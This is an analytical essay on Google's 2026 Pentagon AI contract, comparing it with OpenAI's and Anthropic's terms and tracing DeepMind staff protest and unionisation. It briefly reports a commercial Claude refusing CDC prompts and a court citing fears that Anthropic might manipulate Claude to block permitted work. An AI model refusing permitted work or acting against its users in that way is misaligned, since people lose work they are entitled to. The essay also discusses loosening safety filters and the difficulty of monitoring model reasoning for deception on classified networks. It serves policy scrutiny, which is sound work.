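The law forbids deliberately attacking civilians, among other things, but it does not forbid asking a language model which of 1,000 buildings to strike first. Warren, citing the Congressional Research Service, points out that no American law bans lethal autonomous weapons either. The main American rule on them is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to do so.

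A permission that depends on "purpose" does little to prevent mistakes like the one in Minab. A planner who nominates a school as a target, believing it is a naval building, has the lawful purpose of attacking the navy. The strike may still be unlawful if nobody checked the target properly.

### What "should not be used for" restricts

According to the report, one clause deals with two uses of Google's system: mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons. The parties agree that the system is "not intended for" either use and "should not be used for" them. The words "(including target selection)" follow the mention of autonomous weapons, and the clause ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control".

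Contract drafters normally write "shall not", "will not" or "must not" to create a duty. "Should not" usually expresses an expectation. A court can still treat it as binding if the rest of the contract supports that reading, and a Google manager could at least quote it when complaining about a use. But Alex Turner had reason to call the wording "aspirational", in a post that Axios quotes.

"Not intended for" is weaker still, because it states Google's intent without prohibiting other uses. Manufacturers put similar phrases on product labels to warn customers and limit their own liability.

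The qualification comes after both surveillance and weapons, so it could apply to both. On that reading, domestic mass surveillance would be acceptable as long as people supervised it properly. Google may well have meant to rule out mass surveillance altogether, but its public statements use the same word order and are just as ambiguous.

"Appropriate" has no public definition. The word also appears in the Pentagon's directive, so a government lawyer could argue that any system that complies with the directive also complies with Google's contract. If that argument succeeded, the clause would add nothing to the Pentagon's own rule.

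A precise time requirement would not necessarily be better. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human operator have at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's action, Axios reports. Five seconds may help someone stop a missile, but the twenty-second checks that Israeli officers described in Gaza were four times as long and caught few of the errors that mattered.

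### Whether a human approver satisfies the limit

The agreements almost certainly permit AI-assisted targeting when a person approves each strike. The protection the clause offers in such cases depends on the words "including target selection", which a lawyer could read in two ways.

The bracketed words may only describe how autonomous weapons work, since they select targets. If so, the limit applies only to weapons that act without a person's final approval. Software that proposes a warehouse as a target for an officer to approve is a decision-support system, so it would fall outside the limit, and the clause would not set any standard for the officer's review.

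Alternatively, the bracketed text may make target selection a separate restricted activity. Gemini could then nominate the warehouse only under "appropriate human oversight and control". An officer's twenty-minute review of the original evidence would probably meet that requirement, though approving a summary in twenty seconds might not.

The leaked wording does not settle which reading is correct. The narrower reading fits the grammar better because the bracket directly follows "autonomous weapons". But everyone already understands that an autonomous weapon selects targets, so the parties would have had little reason to mention it unless they wanted to cover something more, which supports the broader reading.

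Suppose Gemini drafted the misleading summary of the warehouse, the officer approved it in twenty seconds, and Google somehow found out. To prove a breach, Google would have to show that the clause covers decision-support systems, that a twenty-second review was not appropriate, and that "should not" creates a duty. The Pentagon could dispute all three. Even if Google won on every point, another clause would deny it the power to intervene.

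### The veto and the safety filters

Under that clause, the agreement "does not confer any right to control or veto" the government's lawful decisions about operations.

This is ordinary in one respect, since a company that sells the Pentagon a fighter jet has no say in where it flies. Few people would want a technology executive to decide in the middle of a war which targets an elected government may attack. The Pentagon's case rests on this strong point. Officials also told reporters that they did not want to conduct mass domestic surveillance or use fully autonomous weapons, according to the Washington Examiner. They objected to giving a private company the final say.

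But a veto over individual decisions is different from a limit that both sides accept in advance, because a government that signs a contract ruling out a use has made that choice itself. The no-veto clause weakens even this kind of limit, since it protects every *lawful* decision, including one that departs from the contract's own statement of what the system should not do. The limit matters mainly for uses the law permits, and for those uses the clause favours the Pentagon.

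The wording leaves Google some room. The clause "does not confer" a right, but this wording does not remove rights that Google may have under other clauses, such as a right to end the contract. The clause also protects only lawful decisions, although Google would rarely know enough about a classified operation to argue that it was illegal.

Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Filters block certain requests or answers separately from the model, which is itself trained to refuse others. Air force planners routinely ask questions that a public chatbot should refuse, such as how best to destroy a building, and a tool that kept refusing to answer would be useless to them.

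Civilian agencies run into this problem too. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that anyone had introduced the restrictions in bad faith.

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The request does not show that OpenAI supplied one.

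The risk in Google's clause is that a single adjustment can remove useful refusals along with useless ones. A model might sensibly refuse to identify a warehouse as a missile store because its newest direct evidence is three years old, but a planner in a hurry would see that refusal as an obstruction to remove. It is unclear from the reported terms whether Google can reject a particular adjustment or must retest the model afterwards.

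### OpenAI's firmer wording

OpenAI reached its own agreement at the end of February and published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It permits use for "all lawful purposes", nearly the same scope as Google's agreement. Its limits are worded more firmly than Google's. OpenAI's system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

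"Will not" creates a duty, but the end of the sentence lets the Pentagon's own policies determine when that duty applies. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date for Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing weapons but no date in the sentence about human control.

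OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, assigns its own security-cleared engineers to the work, and runs the model only in the cloud. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow.

That argument is reasonable for drones, but it doesn't apply to target nomination, because the analysts and officers who handle nominations work at headquarters with a network connection. A cloud model can rank 1,000 buildings for them. OpenAI's contract also bars the model from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval, but the model has not formally taken over the decision if an officer approves each strike. OpenAI's terms therefore also permit AI-assisted targeting, and they set no standard for the officer's review.

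OpenAI added wording on 2 March that the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on people in the United States. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the qualification about intent left an easy loophole. In the same article, Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted OpenAI's announcement that the contract kept intelligence agencies such as the NSA from using the model. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. The two sides had reportedly not yet signed the new text on 3 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

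Much less is public about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Next Web reports that it signed without apparent restrictions. Fortune reports that xAI, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to terms similar to Google's, though the terms may still differ considerably. In July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and whether they were identical.

| Company | Permitted use | Limit on autonomous weapons | Safety filters | Source of the wording |
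|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | Google helps adjust them on request | Leak to The Information |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | "Will not" independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Extracts that OpenAI published |
| xAI | Reportedly similar to Google's | None apparent | Not public | News reports |
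| Anthropic (the Pentagon refused) | All lawful uses except two | No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic cannot step in after delivery | Court record |

Based on the public wording, Google has weaker limits than OpenAI. Turner reaches the same conclusion, and Axios reports that Google's contract is more permissive. Pentagon pressure alone is hard to accept as the explanation, because OpenAI obtained its firmer language first and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If the Pentagon agreed, Google could have had "will not" but settled for "should not". However, OpenAI chose the published extracts, so they may make its limits look stronger than they are.

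### What Anthropic refused, and what it cost

Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon under looser rules than those for ordinary customers, which permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all remaining restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

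Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. This is a strong objection to making "lawful" the only limit. For example, someone can legally buy a million people's location records, and AI can now read them all, which until recently would have taken more staff than anyone had.

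The two restrictions Anthropic sought, on autonomous weapons and surveillance, do not cover target nominations that an officer approves. Claude was running inside Maven during the bombing of Iran while Anthropic was fighting for those restrictions. Even if the Pentagon had accepted these terms, which are the strictest that any of these companies is known to have sought, officers could still have approved AI-generated targets at whatever pace their commanders chose. Critics who present Anthropic's position as the safe alternative to Google's are right about autonomous weapons and surveillance, but not about the speed of human review.

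At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but insisted that no supplier would ever hold a veto. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials had previously used only for foreign companies.

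The Pentagon applied the label under two laws, as a brief by Anthropic (2026) explains, and the court cases have had opposite results. In California, a federal judge ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that the Pentagon was still trying to sign a contract with the company immediately after calling it a danger.

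A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

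Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not force the Pentagon to accept the company's restrictions. The California judge stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The case is about whether it may also punish a company it has decided not to use. The outcome affects how risky it is for Google and the others to ask for a firm limit when their contracts come up for renewal.

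### Google's defence

In Google's fullest public defence, a spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company supports government agencies with logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. This work is useful, and some of it saves lives, as when better maintenance prevents helicopter crashes. But the list gives examples of what Google does and does not restrict what the Pentagon may do, and the reported contract contains no such list.

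The spokesperson also called it responsible to provide access to Google's commercial models through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The point seems to be that Google is selling the military the same general product it sells everyone else, not designing a weapon. Many engineers see a real moral difference there, but the practical difference is smaller, because a targeting program can use an API to summarise a file or rank a list as easily as a maintenance program can use it to order parts. The promise to adjust filters also means that the military's version may not stay the same as everyone else's.

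Google added that it still shares the view, common in government and industry, that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or to run autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". This is a sincere enough statement of most of the companies' position, but it is circular as a defence of the contract because it repeats the word "appropriate", which the contract does not define.

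The best evidence in Google's favour is its withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon prize competition for technology to turn spoken commands into digital instructions for coordinated groups of autonomous drones. Google told the government on 11 February that it was leaving, citing a lack of resources, but the withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to internal records seen by Bloomberg and reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

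Google turned down military money after an internal review, which counts against the view that its internal checks are only for show. But the episode is a limited precedent, because Google gave the government a different reason and so avoided stating a principle it could be held to later. A review can also stop Google from building a particular product much more easily than it can stop a customer from using a general one. A general-purpose model can turn speech into structured commands, and ten weeks after leaving the competition Google licensed Gemini for any lawful purpose. Using Gemini to direct drones would then depend on what oversight the Pentagon considers appropriate.

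### How far the permission widened

The agreements greatly loosen the conditions on government use, but they changed less in other respects. Gemini was available for secret and top-secret work a year earlier, and the 2025 awards already included warfighting. Google's move into military work therefore predates April 2026.

The conditions loosened. The court record shows that the Pentagon first accepted a contract with restrictions from Anthropic, then demanded one with none. The size of the change for Google is uncertain because nobody has published the restrictions in its 2025 contract. Reuters had reported that the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop their standard restrictions on users on classified networks. If Google's old contract included those restrictions, Google gave up a lot in the new one, but the amendment may have changed less than its critics think if the old contract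 already deferred to the Pentagon.

A wider permission is also not evidence of wider use, and the Pentagon's classified uses of Gemini, if any, remain secret.

The agreements may matter most in combination. On the day they were announced, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that relying on a single partner had been irresponsible and that the new deals ensured "diversity of supply". Having several suppliers is sound purchasing, but it also weakens each supplier's position. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it gave the military and its contractors six months to stop using Claude. With several approved models on the same networks, replacing the next company that objects should be quicker, so a threat by Google to withdraw would now put less pressure on the Pentagon than Anthropic's refusal did in February.

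## What Google staff had been led to expect

Between 2014 and 2026, Google and DeepMind made several promises about military work, which differed in what they ruled out. Whether the Pentagon agreement went beyond what staff expected depends on which promise they had relied on.

### The condition of 2014

When Google bought DeepMind, the laboratory's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would ever use their AI for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported in 2024. This was the broadest of the promises and would have excluded any Pentagon contract, even one for translating maintenance manuals, so the 2026 agreement contradicts it.

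But Google made the promise to a few founders and executives, and it isn't public whether it was legally binding or had an end date. The means of enforcing it also disappeared early. DeepMind's leaders had hoped that an independent ethics board would govern the technology, but the board met only once, according to TIME, and Google soon replaced it with the company-wide AI Principles. In 2021 the leaders tried and failed to get more autonomy from Google. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI team.

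Google's cloud business meanwhile sold DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces as part of its ordinary software. A DeepMind employee told TIME in April 2024 that military work "isn't really our decision any more". At least some staff had therefore stopped counting on the 2014 condition two years before the Pentagon agreement.

### Project Maven and the first AI Principles

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage for Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned. Management resisted at first but decided not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

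Google then published its AI Principles, which included a section titled "Applications we will not pursue". It listed weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". According to Turner, the Principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later that year.

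Many employees understood the Principles as a promise to stay out of military work, but TIME points out that the Principles never ruled out selling AI to armed forces. They also let Google build technology that might cause harm if the company concluded that the benefits would "substantially outweigh the risks".

The old wording probably would not have stopped Google from signing the 2026 agreement, because injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model. Critics have a better argument against particular uses, based on the word "implementation". If the Pentagon set up Gemini to rank buildings for attack, that implementation would directly facilitate injury, and Google would have had to refuse it. Under the reported contract, Google has no veto over lawful military decisions, so a company that still held to the 2018 list would have had to sign knowing that it might be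 unable to keep its commitment.

### The pledge on autonomous weapons

Also in 2018, DeepMind signed a public pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean signed as individuals. The signatories promised not to take part in or support any work on lethal autonomous weapons, from design to sale and use.

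Turner argues that signatories who stayed at Google after April 2026 broke the pledge. They kept improving a model for a customer that wants autonomous weapons, and Google had given up the ability to restrict how that customer used it. Turner notes that the Pentagon asked for more money for autonomous weapons in 2026 than for the Marine Corps.

A signatory could reply that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it. There is no public evidence that Gemini is in an autonomous weapon, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. Turner has therefore not proved that any signatory broke the pledge. But signatories who cannot find out how the military uses their model cannot assure anyone that they have kept it. Turner thinks they should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say openly that they no longer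 hold to it, or resign.

Dean left in August. Turner praised the departure as honouring the pledge, while acknowledging that no public information ties it to the Pentagon agreement.

The pledge, like the two restrictions Anthropic fought for, does not cover targets that an officer approves, so it never protected against hasty targeting.

### Project Nimbus and the letter of 2024

Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, their $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel, in 2021. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google had therefore limited its power to refuse a government customer five years before it did something similar for the Pentagon. Training materials leaked in 2022 showed that the AI tools available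 to Israeli ministries, including the defence ministry, could detect faces and track objects.

In April 2024 TIME revealed that Google also had a direct contract with the defence ministry. The next month nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the laboratory, signed a letter to its leaders. They took no position on any particular conflict, but wrote that any involvement with armed forces or weapons manufacturers went against DeepMind's mission and the AI Principles. They asked the leaders to investigate whether such customers were using Google's cloud, cut off military access to DeepMind's technology, and create a body to prevent it in future. They said they believed the leaders shared their concerns.

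Google answered questions about the letter with its usual statement that Nimbus was not directed at sensitive or classified military work. One signatory called the statement "so specifically unspecific" that nobody could tell what it meant.

Staff got a more direct answer at a company meeting in June, when Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told them that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weaponry or mass surveillance. Three people described her statement to TIME, which also saw notes taken at the meeting, making it the best-documented assurance that managers gave staff in person.

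Ibrahim also said that Google's terms of service and acceptable-use policy legally bound its cloud customers. Her promise covered what DeepMind itself would design and deploy, while the policy governed customers' use of general models. A customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate different terms, as the Pentagon later did. Ibrahim may have been sincere, but an engineer in the audience could easily have concluded that the technology would not be used in weapons at all. Four people told TIME that, by August, Google had done none of the three things requested in the letter.

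### The rewriting of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, eight months after Ibrahim's answer, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. The table compares the main rules on military use and what each left open.

| Year | Rule | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No military or surveillance use of DeepMind's AI | No military use, as reported |
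| 2018 | No technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | Other sales to armed forces |
| 2025 | Benefits must "substantially outweigh" the harms | Any use that Google judges worthwhile |
| 2026 | Any lawful government purpose, with a weak limit on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | Nearly any lawful use |

The 2018 Principles already applied a comparison of benefits and harms to risky technology in general, but they ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance however large the expected benefits. After the 2025 revision, Google could judge those uses by the same comparison.

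According to Turner, Hassabis later insisted that nothing had changed about the principles. Their text had changed, but the most charitable reading is that Hassabis meant the weighing of benefits against harms, which did survive. Turner says many colleagues were disappointed when he pointed out the discrepancy in an internal discussion channel on his last day.

Turner also objects that nobody can weigh the harms of uses they aren't allowed to know about. This is a good objection to applying the 2025 rule to a classified contract. Google could estimate the harms in advance from the kinds of work it expected, but it could not check the estimate afterwards.

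### What managers said in spring 2026

Turner published his account on 15 July 2026, after leaving in June. He writes that throughout March senior managers told him not to worry, because Google's leadership shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" agreement. He didn't believe them and circulated a memo predicting that Google would give in. In it he cited the company's many government contracts, the pressure it faced under competition law, and its record of complying with the government when less was at stake.

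Turner is the only source for the claim that managers gave this assurance, and he paraphrases them without naming them. He is also the only source for what happened in April, when he says he contacted Hassabis with a set of proposed contract rules. By his account, Hassabis passed the rules to policy staff, who never told Turner what they thought of them. Turner is a partisan witness who campaigned unsuccessfully against the agreement, but he includes facts that help Google, such as its withdrawal from the drone competition after an ethics review.

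Other parts of the account have outside support. The New York Times reported on a petition to Dean that Turner organised and about 250 colleagues signed. The brief Dean signed in support of Anthropic's lawsuit is a public court document.

More than 600 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai in late April asking him to refuse classified AI work. The letter became public on 27 April, the day Google signed. By 4 May it had around a thousand signatures, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan.

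Turner heard about the agreement at 11.45 that night from a group on the messaging app Signal, and writes that Google never announced it internally. Nolan's source said many colleagues didn't know about it, and that it felt as if Google had made the deal "in the dark".

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue, according to Nolan. Nolan's source described what seems to be the same memo as being about responsible AI and military partnerships, and said it did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement. Employees who read the memo and stayed could no longer claim to have been misled about the company's general direction, though they might still not have known the terms of the agreement.

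### How much staff could have foreseen

Google's defenders can reasonably argue that nobody should have been surprised. The company publicly changed the Principles fourteen months before it signed. Its work for Israel was well known, and in July 2025 the Pentagon openly awarded it a contract that included warfighting. Anyone who joined after February 2025 could have read the current Principles before accepting the job and found no ban on weapons.

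On 26 February 2026, Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel about news reports that Google was close to allowing all lawful uses of Gemini on classified networks. According to the same reports, Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for the Pentagon's unclassified work. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, so many people at DeepMind had two months' notice.

But the public information about Nimbus did not reach everyone who needed it. Sofia Liguori told Biddle that DeepMind had been "a dream company" to her, with an aura of pure research. She knew nothing about Nimbus when she joined in May 2023, though the contract was already two years old. Breese reports that after she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss it in a team meeting and a senior manager refused. She then shared news articles about Nimbus in internal channels. By her account,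 posts containing the word "genocide" were deleted under a policy against aggressive language. If Google discouraged discussion of the contract in these ways, it is partly responsible for what its staff didn't know.

The claim that the agreement went beyond what staff expected is strongest for those who were at DeepMind before 2025. They had seen the weapons ban, and some had heard Ibrahim repeat much of it in person. The claim is weak for recent recruits, unless managers gave others the assurance that Turner describes. Even people who expected a classified contract had reason to be surprised by the terms, because OpenAI had already obtained firmer wording from the same customer.

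### Why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

Project Maven was a single contract with an end date, so Google could satisfy the protesters by letting it lapse. The 2026 agreement covers Gemini, which much of the company now depends on. In 2018 an engineer could refuse to work on Maven and carry on with other projects, but anyone who improves Gemini today also improves it for the Pentagon.

Refusing had also become riskier for Google. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon could have turned to other suppliers, and it had just tried to shut Anthropic out of defence work for refusing. Nolan notes that Google can now argue that refusal would carry serious legal and business risks, an argument that was much harder to make in 2018.

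Organising inside Google has also become harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned from the company over Maven and shares a surname with the Fortune reporter, said that Google later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also said that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened workers' bargaining power. Turner understood that Google disapproved of organising through its large channels, so he noted who had reacted to his posts with a heart and approached them privately.

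The 2018 protest still affected how the Pentagon saw Google years later. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that employees' support for Anthropic's lawsuit had added to their doubts. These doubts may have slowed the negotiations, but they may also have given Google a reason to show the Pentagon that its employees no longer decided such matters.

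Turner thought mass protest was the wrong approach. He judged that Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might back down if Dean threatened to leave. He still believes Dean could have stopped the agreement. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google in a single week in June, and Dean left in August, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. The agreement stayed in place after all three departures, but this neither confirms nor refutes Turner's view, because none of the three is publicly known to have made staying conditional on Google dropping the agreement.

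After Liguori publicised the lifelong gag clause in DeepMind's employment contracts, a Google executive told UK staff in early November that the company would not enforce it against people who criticise Google after leaving, according to Breese. Protest won this concession, which was a much smaller one for Google than giving up a Pentagon contract would have been.

### The union drive

The campaign for a union at DeepMind's London office began with the change to the Principles in February 2025, according to Nolan. It became public as a result of the Pentagon agreement. In early May 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members who voted at DeepMind backed a request for recognition. Only people who had already joined the union could vote, so the percentage does not measure support among all staff. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military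 AI contracts*, wrote that the union would represent around 1,000 staff.

The members want an ethics body, a right to refuse work and the return of the old pledge. They also want Google to stop the US and Israeli armed forces from using its AI. Gizmodo reports that they want stronger protection for whistleblowers too. The union has raised the possibility of research strikes, in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. Staff cannot withhold their work from the Pentagon alone, but a strike would let them withhold it from everyone, including the Pentagon.

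On 19 May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters reported that the two sides had 20 working days to negotiate and could extend that period. If talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition. In August the two sides were still arguing over which employees the unions would represent.

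*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article in a newsletter sympathetic to the union, reported that a ballot was approaching as of 1 December. If a simple majority of those voting backed the union, it could negotiate for about 1,200 people. Organisers hope more than half of the office will vote. They think their position is strong because DeepMind's researchers are scarce and hard to replace, which may be true even though Laura Nolan is right about tech workers in general.

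Winning the ballot would not necessarily give staff a say over military contracts. DeepMind argues that the union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The law largely supports this position, because the statutory procedure gives a recognised union the right to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. Staff would have to pressure DeepMind to agree to an ethics body or a right to refuse military work, including by threatening to strike.

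## Who can see or stop a harmful use

Stopping a harmful use takes both knowledge of it and the power to intervene. The people who know most about a military strike are those who planned it, and outsiders with any power to intervene usually learn of it afterwards, if at all. A research strike at DeepMind could delay the next version of Gemini, but it would not reveal how the Pentagon was using the current one.

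### What Google can see on a closed network

When an ordinary business uses Gemini through an API, its requests go to Google's servers, so Google can scan them for misuse and cut the customer off. A classified network has no connection to the public internet, so the model has to run on machines inside it, and the requests stay there too.

Nobody has published the layout of the Pentagon's Gemini system. Turner guesses that Google supplies servers that answer requests inside the military's own network. If so, Google's reassurance that it provides only API access is true but has no bearing on oversight, because an API doesn't determine who can read the requests.

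Google would probably still know which version it had delivered and what faults the customer had reported. Engineers with security clearances might see more while fixing a fault, but they could not legally describe classified work to colleagues without clearance. Anthropic seems to have been no better informed, although it pressed much harder for limits. Turner writes that Anthropic's chief executive still does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of the school in Minab.

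A closed network also makes it harder to monitor the model itself. Developers look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. On a military network, only military staff could read that reasoning, and Turner doubts they would be trained to spot those signs by default. The Pentagon could fix this by training them.

### Logs, filters and the power to switch off

Logs of what each officer asked and how long each file stayed open would be the best evidence of whether people were really checking targets, but on a closed network the government holds those logs. The government has sought to own similar records elsewhere. Lawfare examined a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, that counted logs and other usage-linked information as government data. The clause exempted technical data with no government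 "usage context" but didn't define the phrase. It was not a Pentagon clause, and the agency revised it in June 2026.

Google could learn from the logs without owning them, but it would need the right to inspect them or to have a neutral person with clearance do so. The leaked terms of its Pentagon contract mention no such right.

Safety filters can work without an outside connection, so Google can leave them in place as a check on a closed network. But even before anyone adjusts them at the Pentagon's request, they can check only the wording of a prompt and cannot detect its purpose. A prompt to summarise three reports about a warehouse looks the same whether the planner wants to deliver food there or bomb it. Google also doesn't find out when a filter refuses a prompt, because only the user sees the refusal.

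Some suppliers could once have threatened to switch a system off, but President Trump moved to end that option on 5 June. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a White House order on AI in national security, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The military reason is that a commander can't rely on software that a supplier might withdraw halfway through an operation. But a supplier that can't switch its system off can do little about a harmful use except complain or decline to provide the next version.

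The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions lasting up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the directive as covering AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is narrower because it requires a repeated pattern of conduct, but Google's lawyers would be reckless to ignore the broader interpretation after what happened to Anthropic.

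### Google's responsibility team

Most of Google's influence therefore comes before it delivers a model, when its own staff can test the system, question a contract or argue for conditions. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that in August 2026 Google was moving some of those staff, its 90-person AI responsibility team, out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. The move raised fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

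The fear about access is plausible because people who work beside a model's developers hear about problems early. The fear about independence also has some basis, since Kent Walker, who heads global affairs, wrote the spring memo supporting Google's military work. But a team closer to the executives who deal with governments might hear about a contract sooner and have more say in it. It isn't public whether the team reviewed the Pentagon agreement. Its members couldn't see what happens on a classified network from either location.

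### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main written rule inside the military is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and is meant to reduce failures and their consequences.

A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive doesn't guarantee this, because it requires only "appropriate" human judgement. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) said the directive exists so that the Pentagon can field autonomous weapons safely and lawfully if it needs them. "Appropriate" judgement may therefore be a decision made before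 launch, with nobody involved when the weapon picks its target.

The directive probably does not cover most AI-assisted targeting at headquarters. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that points out possible targets to an operator, but only as a function of a weapon system. A missile battery's targeting display fits that definition, but a program that ranks 1,000 buildings for a planning staff fits it poorly, because it fires nothing and an officer approves each strike. NOTUS reports that the directive does not cover the use and specific testing of AI more generally.

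CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software connecting the steps from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system itself. This would bring programs like Maven under rules written for weapons. But a broad definition could also capture ordinary databases and require a weapons review for every small repair, including repairs that protect civilians. A definition limited to software that nominates, ranks or describes targets would avoid much of this. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also favours tightening the directive's terms over replacing them, and warns that confusing one category of weapon with another can lead to dangerous oversights.

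Trump's June memorandum ordered a revised directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. No revised version appears to be public as of early December. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that the short deadline would weaken safeguards. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons and by recommendations from decision-support systems.

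Michael Horowitz, who worked on the last revision at the Pentagon and co-wrote two of the studies on automation bias described earlier, told NOTUS that he was less worried. He expects the military to insist on reliable weapons because soldiers have good reason to avoid equipment that fails. That incentive is weaker when a program is technically reliable but passes on an old mistake.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the directive works. The Pentagon refused in 2023 to discuss its review of any particular weapon, and in June 2026 it was still saying little about how it applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

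### The legal duty to verify a target

The law of war applies to an AI-assisted strike regardless of any contract or directive. Article 57 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. Since 2023 it has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

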